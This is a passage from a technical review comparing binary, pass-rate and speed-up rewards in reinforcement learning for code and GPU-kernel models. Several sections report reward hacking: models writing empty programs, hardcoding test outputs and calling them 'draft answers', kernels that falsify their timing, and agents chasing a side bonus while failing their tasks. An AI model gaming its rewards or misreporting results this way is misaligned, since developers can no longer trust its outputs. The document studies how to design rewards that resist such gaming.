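At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain only failures. Bay and Yearick also applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates measured over 64 attempts by the model Llama 3.1 8B. With groups of 8, 44% of groups would contain only successes or only failures. That share would fall to 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64. For 11.2% of the problems, the model had succeeded in all 64 attempts or in none, so larger groups would hardly help with those.

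A common remedy, called dynamic sampling in the DAPO algorithm, is to discard groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and sample other prompts until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, it takes on average 6.7 groups of 16, or 108 rollouts, to get one such group. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick that replaced the language model with a single adjustable number per prompt, this method learned fastest per update but needed 3.5 times as many samples. It also produces no update from a prompt that the model never solves.

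Developers can also start with easier problems and move to harder ones as the model improves. For groups in which every rollout has become correct, *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes adding artificial rollouts with a reward of zero. Adding one to a group of 16 correct rollouts gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.24. Adding more increases that advantage further, but the larger advantages did not improve performance.

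Even when a group contains both correct and incorrect outputs, a binary reward treats all the correct ones alike. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model that always repeats one correct answer therefore scores as well as one that produces many different ones. Training then favours whichever correct solutions appear in the group. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a group is mixed but misses a rare kind of correct solution. If half of all outputs are correct and 5% belong to the rare kind, this happens in 45% of groups of 2, 66% of groups of 8 and 19% of groups of 32. Groups of 2 often produce no update because both outputs receive the same reward, and groups of 32 usually include the rare kind. Groups of intermediate size often produce an update that can make the solutions they missed less likely.

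### What a dense reward adds

A dense reward can rank the responses in a group even when all of them fail. If 16 programs all fail a problem with ten tests, and their test pass rates range from 0 to 0.6, the programs that pass more tests get positive advantages and the others get negative ones.

Not every dense reward distinguishes between wrong outputs. A speed-up reward with a correctness gate gives all wrong GPU kernels the same score, so a group of wrong kernels produces no update, just as it would under a binary reward. When every kernel in the group is correct, a binary reward for correctness also produces no update, while the speed-up reward still favours the faster kernels. The speed-up reward can also favour a rare, fast solution over common, slow ones, but neither reward gives credit to a solution that the model did not sample.

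### Small differences, large advantages

When rewards are dense, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between rollouts. Suppose half a group's kernels have a speed-up of 1.00 and the other half 1.01. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1, exactly as in a group where half the rollouts fail and half pass. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are −0.0053 and +0.0053, one hundredth of their size in the pass-or-fail group.

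Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that a reward only slightly higher than the rest of its group therefore gets the same advantage as a lone success among failures. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the advantages in a group of two rollouts depend only on which reward is higher, so the faster of two kernels gets +1 whether it is 1% faster or ten times as fast.

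Binary rewards mostly avoid this problem because their standard deviation within a group is either zero or well above it. In a group of 16 with both passes and failures, it lies between 0.24 and 0.5, whereas the standard deviation of dense rewards has no such lower limit.

A small difference between scores may be measurement error. With KernelBench's timing noise of up to 3% per run, the median of five runs would still have a standard error of about 1.6%. If the true speed-ups are 1.00 and 1.01, more than 90% of the variance in the group's measured scores could be noise. GRPO would still scale up the advantages so that their standard deviation is 1.

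Random errors favour no kernel in the long run, but each one still changes the weights. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the resulting squared error that is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. For a given amount of noise, halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples this bound. In experiments, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with binary rewards.

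A small but systematic side reward can do more damage than random noise, because it always pushes in the same direction. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. Agents earned 10 points for success and up to 0.1 points for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, differences in this bonus could dominate the group's spread, and GRPO, which divides by that spread, scaled them up to full size. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Making the bonus ten times smaller did not help, because the division cancelled the change, but removing the division brought performance back to that of agents trained without the bonus. Wang's bonus came at every step, but the same arithmetic applies to any small term added to a final score.

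RLOO avoids this amplification, but it doesn't correct for differences in scale between tasks. If one task's speed-ups reach the hundreds and another's stay between 1 and 2, the first task will dominate the update. GRPO's division puts both on the same scale.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not protect against an extreme score within the group. If eight kernels have a speed-up of 1, seven have a speed-up of 2, and one has a speed-up of 800, their GRPO advantages are −0.261, −0.255 and +3.87 respectively. The fastest kernel inflates the standard deviation so much that the reward becomes binary in effect, and training discourages the kernels with a speed-up of 2 almost as strongly as those half as fast. Compressing large speed-ups before computing advantages, such as by taking logarithms, reduces this effect.

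*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* considers dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch as a compromise. Groups whose rewards differ only slightly then get tiny advantages, but one enormous speed-up anywhere in the batch would shrink the advantages on every other task.

### A different objective

Even without noise, a dense reward can steer training away from full success, because its expected value is an average score, which can rise while the success rate falls. The expected value of a binary reward is the success rate itself.

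Suppose a programming problem has ten tests, and a model can approach it in two ways. The first is an efficient algorithm that the model implements correctly half the time. In the other half of its attempts, a bug leaves the program passing only two tests. The second is a simple, slow program that always passes eight tests but times out on the two largest inputs.

| Approach | Expected binary reward | Expected test pass rate |
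|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithm | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Slow program | 0 | 0.80 |

If the model initially uses each approach half the time, it solves the problem in 25% of attempts, with an average test pass rate of 0.70. If training on the test pass rate then leads it to choose the slow program 90% of the time, the average pass rate rises to 0.78 but the success rate falls to 5%. A binary reward would favour the efficient algorithm from the start.

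Both rewards reach their maximum when every program passes every test, so the conflict between them need not be permanent. Training on the test pass rate also favours bug-free versions of the efficient algorithm over buggy ones. Once the model gets that algorithm right more than 75% of the time, the algorithm's average score exceeds 0.80 and training begins to favour it. The outcome depends on whether the model learns to fix the bug before it stops using the algorithm.

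Speed-up rewards can create a similar conflict even when a correctness gate gives incorrect kernels zero reward. A risky optimization that produces a correct kernel half the time, with a speed-up of 3, has an expected reward of 1.5. A safe one that always works, with a speed-up of 1.2, has an expected reward of 1.2. The risky choice may be better if developers can generate several kernels and keep the best, but it is worse if they need one reliable kernel.

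### Information and direction

People sometimes argue for dense rewards because they carry more information. A binary reward carries at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, each reward carries 0.08 bits on average, so 16 rollouts provide about 1.3 bits. A test pass rate with 11 possible values carries up to 3.5 bits per rollout, and a complete ranking of 16 rollouts carries up to 44 bits in total.

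Reinforcement learning can still work with very little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes training Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 samples each. At one bit per sample, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. The team reasoned that so little information should fit in a small adapter. They found that even rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, with about 3 million weights, learned as well as the full model.

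A single bit can be very valuable. If one of two candidates is perfect and the other poor, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes, one bit is enough to pick the perfect one. A running time recorded to six digits has room for about 20 bits, but many of those digits may reflect only timing error. A speculative essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), similarly argues that predicting every token of a text supplies far more bits than a final reward, but that most of those bits have little to do with whether the model completes its task. The essay points out that training a model to imitate its own successful outputs works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

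The mathematics of the update shows why the number of bits is a poor guide. Let y* be a fully correct solution. For a small learning rate η, one update changes its log-probability by approximately

η × Σ Aᵢ × (∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x) · ∇ log π_θ(y* | x))

The product in brackets measures how much raising the probability of rollout yᵢ also raises the probability of y*. The reward affects only the advantages Aᵢ. A denser reward therefore helps if it gives higher scores to rollouts that have more in common with a correct solution, and does harm if it gives them lower scores.

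The ranking can go wrong in the Fibonacci problem from the first section, where a function that returns its input passes two of the three tests. A function with the right recursive logic that wrongly starts the sequence with 1 and 1 passes only one test, because it returns 1, 1 and 89 instead of 0, 1 and 55. If each function makes up half of a group, GRPO gives the useless one an advantage of +1 and the nearly correct one −1. A binary reward would give both functions zero and leave the model unchanged.

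In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that test pass rates gave most groups of sampled programs a wide range of scores. However, updates from groups in which no program passed every test barely raised the probability of a correct solution.

### Verma's case for continuous rewards

Verma takes the opposite view and treats binary rewards as the main cause of what the book calls advantage collapse. As a model improves, it solves the easy prompts on every attempt but still fails the hardest ones every time. Fewer and fewer groups contain both correct and wrong answers, so the reward curve flattens, and developers may wrongly conclude that the model has learned all it can. Verma recommends logging the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.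 If most groups have identical rewards, the reward has stopped producing updates. If rewards still vary within groups while the average is near a plausible ceiling, the model has probably learned what the task can teach it.

The book advises readers to "make the reward continuous wherever you can", because partial credit keeps scores different and so keeps the updates going. Verma's own runs show the problem more clearly than they support this remedy. In the first run, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model never solved the task. Verma fixed this by starting with an easier task rather than by making the reward denser.

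In another run, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with eight attempts per prompt. About 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma nearly stopped the run. But on steps with mixed groups, the average reward was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily from its binary reward. Groups whose attempts all receive the same reward waste computation, but a high share of them does not mean that learning has stopped.

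Verma also reports on a search agent trained on a continuous reward, the F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one. This restored differences within groups, but the share of exactly correct answers then fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward held at about 0.50. Verma therefore qualifies the advice, saying that a binary reward is good enough if the model already succeeds some of the time, and that the best continuous rewards measure the goal itself, such as how closely a box drawn by the model matches the true outline of an object in an image.

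## Does partial credit for unit tests improve code generation?

Rewarding a program for the share of unit tests it passes tends to speed up early training, but it does not reliably produce a better model than rewarding only programs that pass every test. The studies that report a large benefit compare partial credit with a run that used pass-or-fail rewards and barely learned or got worse. Rewards that give extra weight to harder or later tests have done better than the plain test pass rate, but there is little evidence so far.

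The plain pass rate remains a common choice. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it on about 25,000 competition-style programming problems because it "provides a denser learning signal" than a binary reward. But developers want programs that pass every test, and the pass rate is only a proxy for that.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 of the easier problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming competition problems. One version received the test pass rate as its reward, and the other received a binary reward for passing every test. They tested both versions on other CodeContests problems and on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of competition problems.

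| Model | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@128 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| After training on the test pass rate | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| After training on the binary reward | 9.2% | 22.7% | 11.7% | 23.0% |

Bagirov and colleagues concluded that a continuous reward is crucial for this kind of training. They then developed a method that trains a model to maximize the best graded score among several samples.

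Li and colleagues found almost no difference between dense and binary rewards. They trained three models with each reward on 3,521 problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, kept all other settings the same, and tested the models on 403 other problems. They used GRPO for all three models and also RLOO for one.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
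|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the GRPO runs on the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead then shrank. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that the two methods differ because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs while fully correct ones are still scarce.

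Models trained with the pass-rate reward score about 2 points lower on pass@16 than those trained with the binary reward in all four comparisons. This may mean that partial credit reduces the variety of a model's solutions, but the evidence is weak because all four comparisons use the same test problems. In the first comparison, only the binary-trained model solved 15 of the problems, and only the pass-rate-trained model solved 8 others. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

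If partial credit had helped the model get started on problems too hard for a binary reward, the difference should have appeared on the training problems. The two versions of the DeepSeek model had the same result on 97% of these problems, with both solving 2,650 and neither solving 774. Of the remaining 97, one version solved 52 and the other solved 45.

### Why the extra scores did not help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that a problem's tests tend to pass or fail together, which would make the pass rate almost binary. Among groups with at least two different scores, 77.5% had three or more, and 47.2% of the programs in them scored strictly between 0 and 1.

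They then measured whether the updates made correct programs more likely. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and looked at problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. Partial credit should help most on these, because a binary reward produces no update at all. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote candidate solutions, and Li and colleagues kept the 392 problems for which at least one candidate passed every test. Calling that correct solution y*, they applied one small GRPO update from the sampled group and computed

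Δ = log π_θ′(y* | x) − log π_θ(y* | x)

where θ′ stands for the weights after the update. A positive Δ means that the update made the correct solution more likely. Across the 392 problems, the values clustered tightly around zero.

As a check, Li and colleagues added a rewritten copy of the correct solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1. Both rewards then produced noticeably higher values of Δ. This is an easy test, since anything that makes the copy more likely will probably make the original more likely too. But it confirms that the method can detect a useful update, so the values near zero are not simply due to an insensitive measurement.

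Next they picked 20 of the problems at random and applied the update from one program at a time. In many groups, some updates raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it. When updates are small, the effect of the whole group is roughly the sum of these separate effects, so the increases and decreases largely cancelled out.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. The problem gives a grid of integers and asks, for each cell, for the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid into an enormous integer and then divided by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to the correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on the pass rate therefore favoured the first program, even though it needed a new algorithm.

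To find out how common such cases are, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution. They labelled a program helpful if it was close to that solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. On 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. On 225 of the 392 (57.4%), GRPO gave at least one harmful program a positive advantage and at least one helpful program a negative one.

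The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge. When Li and colleagues tried other prompts and a second judge model, GPT-5.4, it ranged from 21.5% to 57.5%, while the 36.5% figure varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%. The labels also rely on a single reference solution, so a program that uses a different algorithm is labelled harmful even if that algorithm could have worked. On most of the 318 problems, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one, so the pass rate is a noisy but still useful guide to correctness. The direct measurements of Δ are stronger evidence because they need no judge. However, they would also miss progress towards a correct solution very different from DeepSeek-R1's.

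Li and colleagues also tried two modified rewards on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. One gave more weight to harder tests, an idea from Xiaomi's MiMo model, and reached a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 steps and the binary reward after that. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout, so starting with partial credit made almost no difference to the final results in this run.

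### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in many ways besides the model.

| Setting | Bagirov and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 2,490 | 3,521 |
| Programs per group | 8 | 16 |
| Passes through the training problems | 1 | About 14 |
| Programs sampled in total | About 20,000 | About 786,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Penalty for drifting from the earlier model | Small | None |

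Neither study varied these settings one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is partly conjecture. The choice of model is unlikely to explain all of it. Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the same size and from the same family as Bagirov and colleagues' model, though it is not specialized for code. Its pass@1 was nearly identical under the two rewards.

Partial credit may have come out ahead in Bagirov and colleagues' study because training was short. Their whole run sampled about as many programs as the first 20 of Li and colleagues' 768 steps. Li and colleagues also saw partial credit lead early on, so the two results may differ only because they trained for longer. The comparison is rough, because Bagirov and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high. In a further experiment, Bagirov and colleagues trained for four epochs, which raised the average share of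 CodeContests tests passed from 39.7% to 42.8%, but they report no binary run of that length.

However, a slow start cannot explain why the binary run fell from 21.1% to 9.2%. Groups in which every program fails should leave the model roughly unchanged, and mixed groups should improve it. Yet pass@128 fell by more than half, so the model also lost most of its rarer solutions.

Something probably went wrong in the optimization. The high learning rate may have contributed. Bagirov and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, so a few noisy groups can still move the weights a long way. The limit of 256 tokens per output may also have contributed, because it cuts off longer programs and leaves almost no room for reasoning. But the pass-rate run improved with the same settings, so partial credit may make training more tolerant of poor settings.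 That would be useful, though it wouldn't show that code models need continuous rewards.

Li and colleagues kept the settings fixed to isolate the effect of the reward. Tuning them for each reward might have improved results with the pass-rate reward more than with the binary reward.

### Correcting for easy tests

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced part of the trouble with partial credit to the mix of tests. They sampled programs from Qwen3-8B for problems in the TACO dataset and counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, so the pass rate mainly reflects how many easy tests a program passes.

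The effect on training follows from the advantage. Let pᵢⱼ be 1 if program i passes test j and 0 otherwise, let ρⱼ be the share of the group that passes test j, and let wⱼ be the weight of that test in the reward. Before any division by the standard deviation, the program's advantage is

Aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ × (pᵢⱼ − ρⱼ)

Wang and colleagues use an example in which 95% of programs pass each of 100 easy tests and 20% pass a single hard one. If all tests count equally, a program that passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones scores 91/101, or 0.90, which is below the group's average of 0.94. Training on the plain pass rate would therefore discourage this program, even though it passed the test that most others failed.

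Their method, VeRPO, instead uses the weights

wⱼ = e^(−2ρⱼ) ÷ nⱼ

where nⱼ is a smoothed count of the tests about as hard as test j. The exponential favours harder tests, and the division prevents a hundred similar tests from counting a hundred times. In the example, each easy test now has a weight of 0.0015 and the hard one has a weight of 0.67. The program scores 0.81 against an average of 0.28, so training encourages it. Whether it really is closer to a full solution still depends on the problem, since it also fails ten tests that nearly every other program passes.

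VeRPO adds this partial credit to a binary reward for passing every test. It also makes two changes unrelated to partial credit. It does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and it gives a smaller binary reward to solutions that take more attempts. In the experiments below, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
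|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Binary, with VeRPO's two other changes | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| Plain pass rate alone | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Plain pass rate plus binary | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's weighted credit alone | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's weighted credit plus binary | 33.1% | 40.4% |

The plain pass rate alone did worse than the binary reward on both benchmarks, which fits Li and colleagues' results. The full method beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces, a set of competition problems. About 3 of those points came from the two other changes, and the remaining 5.8 came from partial credit. Adding the plain pass rate to the binary reward produced only about 1 of those 5.8 points.

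The correction for the number of similar tests seems to matter most. Without it, weighting tests by difficulty and adding the binary reward gave 35.1% on Codeforces, slightly less than the plain pass rate plus the binary reward. Li and colleagues' difficulty weights also lacked this correction and did not help.

In the more common setting where the model gets one attempt, VeRPO beat the binary reward by an average of 1.3 points across six benchmarks, compared with 3.1 points when the model could make several attempts in both training and testing.

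### Giving the last tests more weight

Another approach is to make each further test worth more than the one before. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, run a problem's n tests in order, count the number k that a program passes before its first failure, and use the reward

reward = (k ÷ n)²

With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward, while passing the last adds 0.19. This weakens the incentive to write easy programs that cannot pass every test. In the previous section's ten-test example, the efficient algorithm earns a higher average reward than the slow program under the plain pass rate only if the model gets it right more than 75% of the time. Squaring lowers that threshold to 62.5% if the slow program fails the last two tests and a buggy version of the efficient algorithm passes only the first two.

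The reward also depends on the order of the tests. A program that fails only the first test gets no reward, even if it passes the other 90%.

Fu and colleagues tested the reward by training Qwen3-4B-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve problems and to revise its own earlier attempts. The "linear" reward in the table is k ÷ n without the square.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
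|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Pass or fail | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

The linear reward beat the binary one by at least 4 points, and squaring it added about 2 more. On the older Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues had instead found the binary reward ahead by 2.2 points at pass@1. Part of the difference may come from how Fu and colleagues count passed tests. They stop at the first failure, so a program gets no credit for any tests it passes after that.

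But their binary run was also weak. It improved the model by only 0.2 points on LiveCodeBench v6, and when the models could revise their answers repeatedly, the trained model scored slightly below the untrained one. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues sampled only 8 programs per group. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of 8 contain no correct program, compared with 44% of groups of 16.

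Bagirov and colleagues also found that partial credit did much better than a binary run that taught the model little. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the binary reward raised the Codeforces score from 22.7% to 31.6%, and training on the plain pass rate did worse. Partial credit may therefore be most useful when binary training makes little progress. Before adopting it, developers could check whether larger groups, easier problems or a lower learning rate would improve the binary run.

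### Why some developers chose all-or-nothing rewards

The French company Mistral tried partial credit while developing its reasoning models and decided against it. According to *Magistral* (2025), the company's report on those models, few sampled programs met the strict correctness and speed requirements of competition problems, so the training process discarded many programs because their rewards did not differ enough. Using the test pass rate as the reward cut the amount of discarded data to about a third. After 250 steps, however, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained with a binary reward, and its outputs had lengthened more slowly.

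In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) rejected partial credit because their models exploited it. They were training small models to write less common programming languages, such as Fortran and OCaml. A model that barely knows a language often writes code that does not run, so a small reward for running seems like a natural first step. The researchers gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without error but produced the wrong output. The models learned to write programs that ignored the problem, including empty programs and ones that printed a fixed string.

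They also tried basing the reward on only the public tests, the examples that come with a problem. The models learned to write the expected outputs directly into the code and to describe the result as a "draft answer".

GRPO especially encourages this kind of exploit because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns even a small reward into a full-sized advantage when no program in the group is correct. On Fortran, Qwen3-4B initially solved 0.09% of the training problems. If its successes were spread evenly, only about 3% of groups of 32 would contain a correct program. In nearly all the others, such a reward could reinforce only running without error, which an empty program does reliably.

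The binary reward was enough even for Fortran. Rewards were zero for the first several steps, but in one pass through 5,369 problems the model wrote 11,400 correct programs, compared with 158 in the same number of samples from the untrained model. Its success rate on a Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from 0% to 15%. At first it probably solved mostly easier problems, which would have given it some rewards to learn from. Two smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, did not improve. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues think the problems may have been too hard for them.

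Some forms of partial credit are more vulnerable to these exploits than others. An empty program can run without error on any problem, but it would pass few hidden tests. A reward based on hidden tests is therefore harder to earn without making some progress, although a slow or heuristic program can still earn most of it.

### Tests that check separate requirements

Partial credit may work better for ordinary software development than for competition problems. In a competition, every test usually runs the same algorithm on a different input, so one small bug can make a program fail nearly all the tests, while a program that is far too slow can pass most of them. When a developer asks for a new feature, different tests can check different requirements, such as the output format or how the program handles an unusual input, so a program that passes more tests has often completed more of the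 work.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used partial credit for this kind of work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Experts wrote 1,700 tasks whose requirements could each be checked separately, and Mehta and colleagues used them to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. For changes to existing software, the reward was

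reward = (new checks passed ÷ new checks) × 1[all tests of existing behaviour still pass]

A program that passes 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25, but a program that breaks an existing feature scores zero even if it passes all 12. The model therefore cannot earn credit for new features by breaking old ones.

After one pass through the training tasks, the model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark for adding features to existing software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. It also improved on the other four benchmarks in the study. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE passed a median of 86% of the required tests. On tasks like these, a partial score can distinguish an attempt that overlooked one requirement from one that overlooked several.

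But Mehta and colleagues did only one training run and didn't compare it with a run that used a binary reward. A model that already solves 31% of such tasks would also learn something from a binary reward, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

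## What happens when the score itself is the goal, as in making GPU code faster?

Developers write GPU kernels for speed, so if two kernels are both correct, the faster one is better. A speed-up therefore measures what developers want directly, while a test pass rate is only a proxy. With accurate timing, a speed-up reward puts correct kernels in the right order. But training also depends on the gaps between rewards, and the plain speed-up makes a few of those gaps very large. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward with only four values produced faster kernels than the plain speed-up did. This is good evidence against using the plain speed-up as a reward. It is only weak evidence that coarseness itself helps, because the four-valued reward also limits outliers and puts all tasks on the same scale.

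The gap between two kernels depends on how we measure speed. Suppose the reference program takes 1 millisecond. A kernel with a speed-up of 1.2 saves 0.167 milliseconds, one with a speed-up of 20 saves 0.950, and one with a speed-up of 40 saves 0.975. The step from 20 to 40 is a hundred times as big as the step from 1 to 1.2 when measured in speed-ups, almost four times as big on a logarithmic scale, and less than a sixth as big when measured in time saved. All three scales rank the kernels identically, but training on each would favor different improvements.

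Designers of speed rewards must also account for running times that vary between measurements, occasional speed-ups far larger than the rest, and tasks that differ widely in how much faster the code can get.

### Timing a kernel reliably

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model on all 250 KernelBench tasks with speed-ups as rewards. Repeated timings of the same kernel varied enough to make training unstable, so they adopted an unusually thorough procedure:

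1. Reserve a whole GPU for each measurement.
2. Run the new kernel and the reference in pairs, in random order, because whichever runs second often benefits from a warm cache.
3. Repeat for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million pairs.
4. Divide the resulting speed-ups into seven buckets and average each one. Discard the measurement if the variance between the averages exceeds 0.005.
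5. Take the median of the seven averages and round it towards 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
6. If the speed-up is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, measure it again on another GPU of the same type. Accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%.

At 30 minutes per kernel, this procedure would take 80 GPU-hours to time the 160 kernels in one step of Barnes's experiment. The limit in step 4 is also fairly loose, since a variance of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07. For a kernel that is only as fast as the reference, the median of seven such averages could still be off by about 0.03, although most measurements are probably more accurate than this worst case.

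Measuring on a second GPU protects against hardware glitches but not against a kernel that falsifies its timing, because the same trick would work on the second GPU.

### Turning speed-ups into rewards

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. They kept the plain speed-up and added a bonus for correctness:

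reward = (0.3 + speed-up) × 1[correct]

The bonus gives even a very slow correct kernel a clear advantage over a wrong one. It does nothing about outliers.

For their model, Li, Wang and colleagues standardized the speed-ups by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then clipped the results to between −1.5 and 1.5. They chose 1.5 because a 1.5-fold speed-up over PyTorch is already a significant gain, but the clipped scores measure standard deviations from the mean rather than multiples of PyTorch's speed.

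Dai and colleagues based the reward on milestones instead of the speed-up itself. A wrong kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the correct kernel takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer, by the same margin.

Several designs from 2026 use logarithms. For a comparison run with GRPO, Guo, Lin and Yang (2026), in *DRTriton*, gave each correct kernel

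reward = 1 + f(speed-up)

and zero to each wrong one. The logarithm was their preferred choice for f. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, used the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up and limited it to between −0.5 and 4, so that speed-ups above 16 earn nothing extra. They subtracted a penalty if the running time fluctuated. A program that compiled but failed some tests got −2 times the share of tests it failed, and one that did not compile got −3. They also added a score from a small learned model that judges the structure of the code, so their full reward goes beyond measured results.

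Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, squared the logarithm and set a cap:

reward = 0.4 × 1[compiles] + 1[correct] × (1 + min(0.375 × (log₂ speed-up)², 1.5))

The speed term applies only to speed-ups of at least 1 and reaches its cap at a speed-up of 4. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes another capped speed term, in a reward that treats anomalous speed-ups as failures.

The table applies these rewards to four kernels. One compiles but fails every test, and the others are correct, with speed-ups of 0.9, 1.2 and 20 over ordinary PyTorch. The table assumes steady running times, natural logarithms in Guo and colleagues' reward, and a torch.compile version that runs 1.3 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. The row for Mahmud and colleagues leaves out their learned score. The last column gives the GRPO advantage of the kernel with a speed-up of 1.2, treating the four kernels as a group,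 whichever algorithm the developers used.

| Reward | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.2 | 20 | Advantage at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speed-up | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 20 | −0.52 |
| Baronio and colleagues | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 20.3 | −0.50 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, after clipping | −0.66 | −0.55 | −0.52 | 1.5 | −0.51 |
| Guo and colleagues, with GRPO | 0 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 4.00 | −0.22 |
| Mahmud and colleagues | −2 | −0.15 | 0.26 | 4 | −0.12 |
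| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 | 2.9 | −0.12 |
| Tehrani and colleagues (first section) | 0 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.19 |
| Dai and colleagues | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | +0.51 |

Every reward ranks the four kernels in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. Raising the speed-up from 0.9 to 1.2 turns a slowdown into a useful gain. That step covers 1.5% of the distance between the lowest and highest rewards when the reward is the plain speed-up, 7% under Guo and colleagues' logarithm, and 25% under the milestones.

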